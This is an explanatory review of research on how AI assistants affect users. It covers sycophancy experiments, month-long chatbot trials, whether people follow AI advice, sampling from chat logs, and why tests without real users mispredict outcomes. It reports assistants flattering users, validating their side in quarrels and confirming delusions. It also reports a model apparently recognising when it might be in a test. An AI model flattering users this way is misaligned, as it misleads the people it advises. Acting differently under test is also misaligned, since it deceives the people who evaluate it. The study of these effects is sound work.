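### Why two experiments on sycophancy disagree

Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary, sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Cheng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their experiments differ in several ways:

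| | Cheng and colleagues, own conflicts | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A past quarrel with someone the user knows | An unfamiliar problem |
| Source of the facts | The user's own account | A description drafted by the researchers |
| Comparison | An assistant that condemns the user | No chat |
| Outcome | Stated beliefs and intentions | A decision, usually with money at stake |

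The choice of comparison alone could explain the disagreement. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their two chatbots with each other, the more sycophantic one left people about 0.19 standard deviations further apart. Both teams therefore found that people hold their own view more firmly after a more flattering conversation. Their results would conflict only if Cheng and colleagues had compared talking to a sycophantic assistant with talking to nobody, which they did not do.

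The percentages in the *Science* paper imply that participants rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after the sycophantic chat and 4.2 after the critical one. The experiment can't show how much each chat contributed to this difference, because it didn't measure how people would have rated themselves without a chat. If they would have given 4.2, flattery caused the whole difference. If they would have given 5.2, criticism caused all of it. If they would have given 5.5, even the sycophantic assistant made people doubt themselves a little, which would fit the depolarisation that Conlon and Schwardmann found.

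Some evidence suggests that criticism played a large part. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) mention an additional experiment with 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict scenario, the sycophantic assistant had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes are similar but not identical to those of Cheng and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann also report that Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, although models explicitly instructed to flatter or to challenge sometimes did.

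The type of situation probably matters as well. A chatbot that knows the tax schedule can correct a user's mistake while praising the user's reasoning. In a quarrel, the most useful thing it could add may be the other person's view, which the sycophantic assistant of Cheng and colleagues mentioned in fewer than 10% of its replies. Conlon and Schwardmann found about as much depolarisation in moral tasks as in other tasks, so a moral subject alone does not seem to make sycophancy more dangerous. But their moral tasks involved decisions such as sharing three dollars with a stranger, which is very different from deciding whether to forgive a sister.

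The difference between stated intentions and paid choices seems a weaker explanation. People can say they would apologise without having to do it, so their ratings may exaggerate what they would do. Exaggeration could make an effect look bigger, but it would not obviously turn depolarisation into polarisation. The one task in which Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot significantly polarised people was hypothetical, but a single task is weak evidence.

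An experiment could test these explanations together. Researchers would recruit people with an unresolved conflict and ask which way they were leaning, for example towards apologising or waiting. They would then randomly assign each person to no chat, an ordinary assistant, a neutral one, a flattering one or a critical one. Each person would also do several of the 30 tasks under the same condition. Two weeks later, the researchers would ask each person what they had done about the conflict, and ideally ask the other party too.

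If the ordinary assistant moved people away from their leanings in the tasks but further toward them in their own conflicts, the type of situation would explain the disagreement. If it moved people away from their leanings in both, and only the difference between flattery and criticism resembled the *Science* result, the comparison condition would explain the disagreement. If intentions changed but actions did not, the effect Cheng and colleagues measured would be real but less consequential.

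The two studies also differ on whether people like sycophancy. Participants in the *Science* experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return for similar questions. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Here too, the studies made different comparisons. An ordinary chatbot is already fairly flattering and may be much more pleasant than one that condemns its user. People may also want different things from an assistant when they can earn a bonus than when they have fallen out with a friend.

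### Three weeks of personal dilemmas

All of these experiments used short conversations. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who did not work on the *Science* paper, says that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model. If so, an audit of single replies would underestimate it.

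Ibrahim and colleagues, some of whom also co-wrote the *Science* paper, tested repeated use in five experiments with 3,075 people. Participants discussed personal situations they wanted advice on. The experiments mainly compared sycophantic assistants with neutral ones. To make a neutral assistant, the researchers had a model write a reply and then used a second request to remove any approving language.

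Three of the experiments prepared the ground for the longer one:

- When 228 people rated what support they wanted, they valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. They valued practical information about equally from both.
- Among 391 people who talked to an assistant, those with the sycophantic one felt more understood and validated than those with the neutral one. They did not feel significantly better informed.
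- In an experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

The long experiment assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. They picked each topic from a list of 16 and supplied the details from their own lives. The researchers had written the list around actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because an assistant's approval could do harm in those cases. Björkman recommended in 1969 that samples lean towards situations that matter, as this one does. Such a sample makes an effect easier to detect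 but doesn't show how large the effect would be across all the advice people seek.

After three weeks, people in the sycophantic group were still more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from the assistant, but the gap on a 7-point scale was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

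The researchers had named four primary outcomes in advance, and only the preference for advice from the assistant changed significantly. Sycophancy had no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them, on their intellectual humility, or on how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory finding, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The assistant also had no memory of earlier conversations, whereas many people now use assistants that do.

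In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants for three turns each without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, and they tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The *Science* paper also found that people preferred a sycophantic assistant, and here the alternatives included a neutral one.

### Four weeks on an assigned topic

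Researchers can also keep the assistant much the same and vary what people talk about. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, which produced more than 300,000 messages.

The trial combined three kinds of conversation with three modes: text, a neutral voice and a more emotionally expressive voice. One third of the participants could talk about anything. Another third received a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest received an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology. The people with personal prompts talked about their own lives, but the researchers chose the subject and the day, so only the open-ended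 group decided what to bring to the assistant.

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm. In their March 2025 analysis, people given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than those in open conversation but less dependent on the chatbot, and voice users did slightly better than text users. These differences were between 0.03 and 0.11 points, on scales that span three or four points.

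It is doubtful that the conditions caused even these small differences, because the analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, which the conditions had also changed. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Suppose that all sorts of people talk to the voice for six minutes, but only the loneliest text users chat for that long. Comparing voice and text users with equal daily use would then favour voice, even if it had no effect on anyone's loneliness. A later revision of the paper reports no significant overall effects of the assigned conditions.

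The stronger pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others, depended on the chatbot more and had more problematic use. But the researchers let participants decide how long to use it, and average daily use ranged from about one minute to nearly 28. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

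The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation but not a change in loneliness during the month. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people different usage limits or encourage some of them to use the chatbot more. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused the fall.

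*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes another month-long trial, in which people who discussed emotional issues with an AI had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people who discussed politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). An AI that behaved as though it wanted a relationship with the user made people feel better in the moment but had no discernible effect on their emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). Measuring only mood after each chat would have missed that the benefit did not last.

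### Whether people follow the advice

Most of these experiments measured feelings and intentions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked what people did afterwards. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In July 2025, they had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the assistant's instructions differed between these groups. A ninth group discussed hobbies. About 95% of the participants returned two to three weeks later.

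Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had only talked about hobbies. Both figures may overstate the assistant's influence. People may readily say that they followed a suggestion, especially to the researchers who arranged for them to receive it, and some would have done the same thing without it. The difference of 16 percentage points is better evidence that people act on personal advice in particular, but it could also reflect how easy the suggestions were to put off, since trying a new board game and asking for a promotion differ in that respect.

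Giving the assistant the participant's questionnaire answers and personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling it to be more cautious or more specific made no reliable difference. People who described their problem as very serious had the lowest rate of any group, though 62% still reported following the advice, so they may have been somewhat more careful. People also do not follow all advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

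Well-being did not improve as a result. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies (0.09 lower on the study's combined well-being score). Two to three weeks later, the difference between the two groups' changes in well-being was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Luettgau and colleagues conclude that personal advice had no more lasting benefit than casual conversation. They cannot say whether advice was better than no conversation, because every group talked to the assistant.

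People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who did not, but this was also true in the hobby group. Those who act on suggestions may have more energy, or may have been getting better anyway. The researchers could not assign anyone to follow advice, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between heavy and light users in the four-week trial.

They also checked whether the averages hid harm to some individuals. On short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, about 6% to 8% of participants in each condition got noticeably worse or moved into the range that suggests a disorder, with no clear difference between conditions. However, participants mostly raised fairly minor problems, and a second AI model checked every reply and blocked those it classified as harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially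 harmful reply in a single 20-minute conversation.

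## Records of real use as a source of situations

Even when participants bring their own problems, researchers usually decide which kinds of problem qualify and when the conversation takes place. In ordinary use, people decide for themselves what to ask, when to ask it and how to word it, and the company that runs the assistant usually keeps chat logs. These logs are close to the list of situations that Brunswik lacked in 1944.

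A researcher with access to a log can draw conversations from it at random to estimate how common something is across the whole log. Whether the estimate applies more widely depends on whose conversations the log contains, and existing logs differ a great deal in this respect.

### Public logs

The best-known public log is *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone online who agreed to share their transcripts anonymously. They collected a million conversations, along with the time, the user's state and country, and a scrambled version of the user's internet address. The scrambled address gives researchers a rough idea of which conversations came from the same person.

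*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew its sample from WildChat. The researchers started with 1,039,785 transcripts and kept the 478,498 in English. They removed conversations that the AI had immediately refused and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew 100,000 of the rest at random. Because the draw was random, the sample supports conclusions about the conversations that remained. But each exclusion narrowed the population it represents, and the language filter alone removed more than half of the transcripts. The sample can't show how often an assistant fails people who write in Spanish or whose requests are too vague to categorise.

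WildChat's users are also unusual. They found the service on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and agreed to be recorded in return for free access. People with something private to discuss had a reason to go elsewhere. A similar dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a demonstration site and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. It covers 25 models, but *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that it contains little information about the users.

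The two logs contain noticeably different conversations. *WildVis* (2024), which introduces a tool for exploring them, reports a cluster of requests for Midjourney prompts (instructions for an image generator) in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. These clusters probably reflect who came across each site more than what the public wants from an assistant.

A larger dataset doesn't solve this problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a later version, WildChat-4.8M, and found huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of the period. This traffic did not look like real conversation, and a random sample of the raw file would have included it. The researchers used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of it.

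### Company records

Companies have much better sampling frames for their own products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of use, and the share unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classifies 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing (such as drafting a text) and 11% as expressing, which includes personal reflection and play.

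A language model sorted the messages by following written instructions, with up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read them. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. A Harvard Business Review article had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it relied on posts in online forums. People may post about an assistant that comforted them more readily than about one that fixed their grammar, so forum posts are a poor guide to how common each use is.

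OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. According to the documentation for the first release, OpenAI classifies 100,000 messages a month from accounts with a stated age of at least 18. That is enough for common topics, but something that occurs in 0.01% of messages would appear only about ten times a month, and OpenAI then adds random noise to protect privacy. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use.

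Anthropic studies its assistant, Claude, with a system called Clio, which uses AI models to find patterns in millions of conversations without people reading them (*Clio*, 2024). A model describes each conversation briefly and leaves out identifying details. The system groups similar descriptions, summarises each group and deletes groups with few conversations or users. Another model then checks the summaries for private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could still extract private information from such summaries.

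Deleting small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it also removes rare situations from the summaries. To find those situations, a researcher would need to run a classifier on every conversation.

A study of AI assistants that drew its situations only from Claude logs would get a very different mix from one that used only ChatGPT logs. Software development accounted for about 40% of conversations in a December 2025 sample from Claude, whereas programming made up 4.2% of messages in the ChatGPT study. The two figures use different categories and units, but these differences are probably too small to explain such a large gap.

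### Emotional use and rare harms

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) is a companion study to the MIT trial that covers ordinary use of ChatGPT. The researchers ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness or the assistant calling the user by a pet name. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

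Even among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most people triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth of users for each classifier triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint statement by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, warns that averages across the platform may hide effects on this small group.

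These rates apply only to voice conversations. In a separate set of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. Applying the voice figures to all of ChatGPT would therefore exaggerate how common emotional use is.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for rarer and more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect the user's values. One model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation counts as severe if the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot.

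The table sets their results beside those in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| What the classifier looked for | Unit | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% | OpenAI |
| The same | Messages | 0.01% | OpenAI |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a week | 0.15% | OpenAI |
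| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Users active in a week | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| The same | Messages | 0.03% | OpenAI |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversations | 0.076% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | Conversations | About 0.3% | Sharma and colleagues |

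Small percentages can still describe many people. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week.

The rates also vary greatly by subject. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for one of the three problems in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software. A researcher who studied only relationship advice would report a rate at least eight times as high as one who studied only programming help.

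All these figures depend on classifiers, and rare events are hard to classify. Suppose that 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and that a classifier finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 1,100 messages, about 1,000 of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human rating. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level whenever people had chosen none, mild or moderate. The rates in the table are therefore better evidence that these problems are rare than of their exact rates.

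### Asking people what they have encountered

Some situations don't appear in logs researchers can easily get. If a scammer's chatbot deceives someone on a dating site, neither the scammer nor the site is likely to share the conversation. Researchers can ask people about such encounters instead.

The UK AI Security Institute used people's reports of real encounters to write the scenarios for *REALITYTEST* (2026), which tests whether AI systems admit to being AI. The researchers asked 503 British adults about times when they were unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. Nearly 63% had had this experience, mostly with customer service. Few mentioned fraud or impersonation, so the researchers also searched Reddit for discussions of rarer, higher-stakes cases. They gathered 356 reports in all.

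The researchers then showed these scenarios to 784 people from 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the 3,152 responses. In others, they asked personal questions, such as whether the speaker was married, or requested a video call. Questions written by an AI model were much more alike than those written by people.

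When the researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models, wording accounted for 26% of the variation in whether a model disclosed that it was an AI, and the choice of model for 18%. If they had written a few questions themselves, they could easily have misjudged how honest the models were.

People's reports also miss the most successful deceptions, because someone who never suspected the chatbot has nothing to report. The reports don't determine how much each kind of scenario counts in the results, either. Customer service accounted for 277 of the 356 reports and triage (sorting requests by urgency) for one, yet each is one of the benchmark's four scenario categories. The average disclosure rate is the proportion of all responses that disclose. To estimate how often people get an honest answer in ordinary encounters, the researchers would have to weight the scenarios by how common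 they were in the survey.

### From a log to a study

The following procedure turns a log into a set of study situations. It uses the earlier invented claim that one in 50 people who ask an assistant about symptoms puts off seeing a doctor as a result.

1. **State the claim.** This one gives a rate among people and says that the assistant caused the delay. Testing it requires a representative sample, a comparison condition and a later check on who saw a doctor.
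2. **Define the reference class.** It might be adults in one country who ask a general-purpose assistant about a new symptom of their own during a given year. This excludes medical students doing coursework and parents asking about a child. As with the city quizzes, a different boundary could give a different result.
3. **Pick a frame.** The company's own log is best. If the researcher can get only a public log, the report should say who is probably missing from it.
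4. **Choose the unit.** Because the claim counts people, the researcher should draw people first and then one conversation about symptoms from each.
5. **Stratify.** The researcher divides the conversations by features that could change the effect, such as how urgent the symptom is, and records the size of each group.
6. **Draw at random within each group.** Urgent symptoms may need a larger share of the sample than they have in the log.
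7. **Rebuild the conversations as study situations.** The researcher can recruit people who have similar symptoms now, or write cases that change the identifying details but keep the original omissions, mistakes and mood. Later messages in a log respond to the old assistant's replies, so a live test can usually reuse only the opening. Some researchers build simulated users from logs to supply the rest.
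8. **Reweight the results.** Each group counts in proportion to its share of the reference class.

Rebuilding a situation from a record is the step most likely to introduce errors. A paid participant who reads a frightened person's message about chest pain isn't frightened, even if the researcher keeps the exact wording. Sampling from records can give a study a realistic mix of cases, but the participants don't have as much at stake as the original users did.

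### Messages, conversations, people and weeks

A random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users, because each conversation is another chance to be selected. One cleaning step in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed 3,099 IP addresses with 677,000 conversations, or about 218 each. The remaining addresses averaged 1.4 conversations.

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users in a week. 900 have one conversation each and 100 have 21 each, which makes 3,000 conversations. The heavy users are 10% of the people but account for 70% of the conversations, so a researcher who samples conversations at random will mostly be studying heavy users.

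Suppose that 210 of the 3,000 conversations, or 7%, show signs of emotional dependence, and that all 210 come from heavy users. If ten people produced them all, 1% of users are affected, but if all 100 heavy users had two or three each, 10% are. A company deciding how to help these users would want to know which case it faces, but it can't tell from a sample of conversations without user identifiers.

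Rates also depend on the time period they cover. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent is a share of the users active in a given week. Over a year, the figure for a stable group of users would be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if different people showed them each week. The true figure presumably lies somewhere in between, but the weekly rate alone doesn't show where.

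Researchers who have only a sample of conversations can partly correct for heavy use if they know how many conversations each user had. They can weight each sampled conversation by one divided by that user's total, so that an occasional user's single conversation counts as much as all 21 of a heavy user's. This weighting suits questions about people, but the unweighted sample is the right one for measuring how much harmful text an assistant produces in total.

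### Oversampling and reweighting

A researcher needs about 3,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, by the same calculation used earlier for ruling out harm. Collecting 100 cases to find out what leads to the harm would take about 100,000 conversations.

To sample a rare group heavily, as in the earlier example of users in crisis, researchers need a way to find it, usually a classifier. A log might contain a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, and a classifier might flag 10,000 conversations, including 900 of the harmful ones. A researcher who reads 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations will find about 90 harmful ones in the first group and probably none in the second. Weighting each group by its share of the log gives an estimated share of harmful conversations of 0.01 × 9% + 0.99 × 0%,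 or 0.09%, close to the true 0.1%.

Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the unflagged group, which makes up 99% of the log. Finding no cases in 1,000 unflagged conversations is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3% in that group, so the overall rate could be nearly 0.4%, more than four times the estimate. To narrow this range, the researcher has to read many more unflagged conversations or get good evidence of how much the classifier misses. Filters do miss relevant conversations in practice. In a test, the first filter used by Sharma and colleagues missed at least 10% of them.

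Reweighting can also reverse the sign of an average effect. Suppose an assistant raises well-being by 0.1 standard deviations in 99% of situations and lowers it by 0.5 in the other 1%. The weighted average is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = +0.094. In a study with equal numbers of both kinds of situation, the average would be (0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.2. Both averages are correct, but they are useful for different decisions.

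| Decision | Effect to use |
|---|---|
| Whether to offer the assistant to everyone or to nobody | +0.094 |
| How the assistant should behave in the rare situations | −0.5 |
| Whether to use it in a service where half the conversations are of the rare kind | −0.2 |

For this assistant, the average becomes negative once rare situations make up more than one in six. A company could reasonably offer it to the public but keep it off a crisis line. For general use, the equal-weight average treats each rare situation as 99 times as important as a common one. Someone might defend that weighting as a value judgement, but it should be a deliberate choice.

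Even the weighted average is a safe guide only if small gains for many people can make up for a large loss to a few. If the rare loss is a death, most people would want to see the results for the two groups separately, whatever the average. If a company can detect the rare situations, it can change the assistant's behaviour in those situations alone.

In October 2025, OpenAI's updated GPT-5 model gave the desired kind of response in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. The company had deliberately picked cases in which models were likely to fail. The comparison is useful for improving the model, but OpenAI points out that the remaining 8% is not the failure rate in real mental health conversations, though readers could easily confuse the two.

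### What logs leave out

Conversation logs don't show what users do afterwards unless they return and report it. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had taken an action out of line with their own values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group had sent a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me". Others may have regretted a message without telling Claude, or told it in a new conversation. The researchers therefore think their figures are probably too low, though classification errors could have made them too high.

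Users' ratings don't fill this gap, because people may like a conversation that later harms them. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. To learn what happened afterwards, researchers would have to recruit users who agree to share their logs and answer questions weeks later, and those volunteers might differ from other users.

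Privacy limits how researchers can use real conversations. WildChat's users agreed to publication, which probably kept out the most sensitive subjects. Anthropic and OpenAI can include those subjects because automated systems read the conversations, but the resulting summaries and category labels lack the detail needed to rebuild a situation. As a workable compromise, a company could draw the sample and write disguised cases, and independent researchers could check them against the originals under strict confidentiality.

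Without such an arrangement, outsiders have to rely on the companies. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analysed logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that its researchers can't release, and repeated the analysis on WildChat so that others could check it. The main estimates of harm on ChatGPT and Claude come from staff of the companies that sell them, who also decided what counts as harm. Sharma and colleagues published their classifier instructions, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own product.

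Logs also go out of date. The original WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages after a new image tool came out in April.

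The rate of harm may change too. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the people giving feedback may also have changed, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

When only the mix of situations has changed, researchers can keep the effects they measured in each group and update the weights from a newer log, which costs much less than a new experiment. If a new model answers the same messages differently, they have to measure the effects again.

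## How well tests without real users predict results with them

Measuring a new model's effects on people takes participants, money and weeks of work, so many researchers use cheaper substitutes. They ask the model questions directly, or they have it talk to a simulated user. Either kind of test can run thousands of times overnight, but no real user decides what to tell the assistant or is affected by its answer.

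A test without real users can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. For example, it might rank assistants correctly by helpfulness but badly misjudge how much any of them helps.

### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared both substitutes with people on the same cases. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

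Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models, and had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models.

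| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the best course of action about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if 33% of people with a model named a relevant condition, about 46% of people without a model would have done so. A developer who had tested only the models would have expected them to help people a great deal.

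The simulated users came closer than the models alone to the human results for naming conditions, but not for choosing a course of action. Their scores also varied across scenarios differently from people's. For the course of action, a 10-point difference between scenarios in simulated users' scores corresponded to a difference of only 2 to 3 points in people's scores. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, and a moderate relationship is still possible. There is clearer evidence that the simulated users' choices lacked variety, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model they chose the best course of action either every time or never.

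Scores on exam questions predicted people's results no better. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right.

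### Where the conversations failed

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. The drop from models to participants was larger. Participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one.

On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions in a conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. One participant said they trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Whether that was a good reason depends on how well the model's confidence predicted its accuracy, which the study did not measure.

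Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of these. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. Elsewhere in the study, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice. One reply recommended lying down in a dark room, and the other recommended emergency care.

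A test that starts with a doctor's complete description can't show what happens when users leave things out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". Somebody has already turned the patient's experience into a case before the test begins, which in a clinic is a large part of the doctor's work. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis for 66 patients.

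### Acted symptoms and newer models

The participants in the *Nature Medicine* study were acting as patients, so they had no pain or fear and couldn't press on a sore spot to answer a follow-up question. But they could copy from a tidy written list of symptoms, which patients don't have. The first difference probably made the task harder than it is for patients and the second made it easier, so it isn't clear whether patients would do better or worse. Most of the conditions were also common ones that people might recognise without help.

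The three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users will too. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, which would reduce the first loss. They would also have to make it easier for people to tell which suggestion to act on.

Some research on newer systems has gone back to testing them without people. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions, in January 2026. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers tested it with 60 written cases, each under 16 conditions in a factorial design. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in borderline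 cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendations shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that this test was more like an exam than a conversation, because the system had to answer A, B, C or D and could not ask clarifying questions. They gave five other recent models 17 scenarios and found that the models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when the messages were written as a patient might write them than in the exam format. The figure of 52% may therefore be too high for ordinary use, but their result doesn't show by how much, because they didn't test ChatGPT Health itself or include any patients.

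Assistants may also act differently when a situation looks like a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that one new model usually considered that it might be in a test.

### The same prompts in people's own accounts

A model may answer a test question differently than it would answer a user who typed the same words. Researchers usually send each question to a model with no record of earlier conversations, while consumer apps often store facts about their users and draw on them when answering.

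For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, such as restaurants, films or companies. The other four came from benchmarks of knowledge and ethics. For comparison, the researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user history.

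Without user history, answers to the question about companies included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% of the time. In people's own accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%. Answers to all nine recommendation questions varied more in people's own accounts, on each of three measures of variety.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce this variety with three kinds of simulated profile:

- History: a randomly chosen conversation from the public log WildChat, placed before the question.
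- RAG (retrieval-augmented generation): the parts of a WildChat user's history that seemed most relevant to the question.
- Profile: a short description of the person asking.

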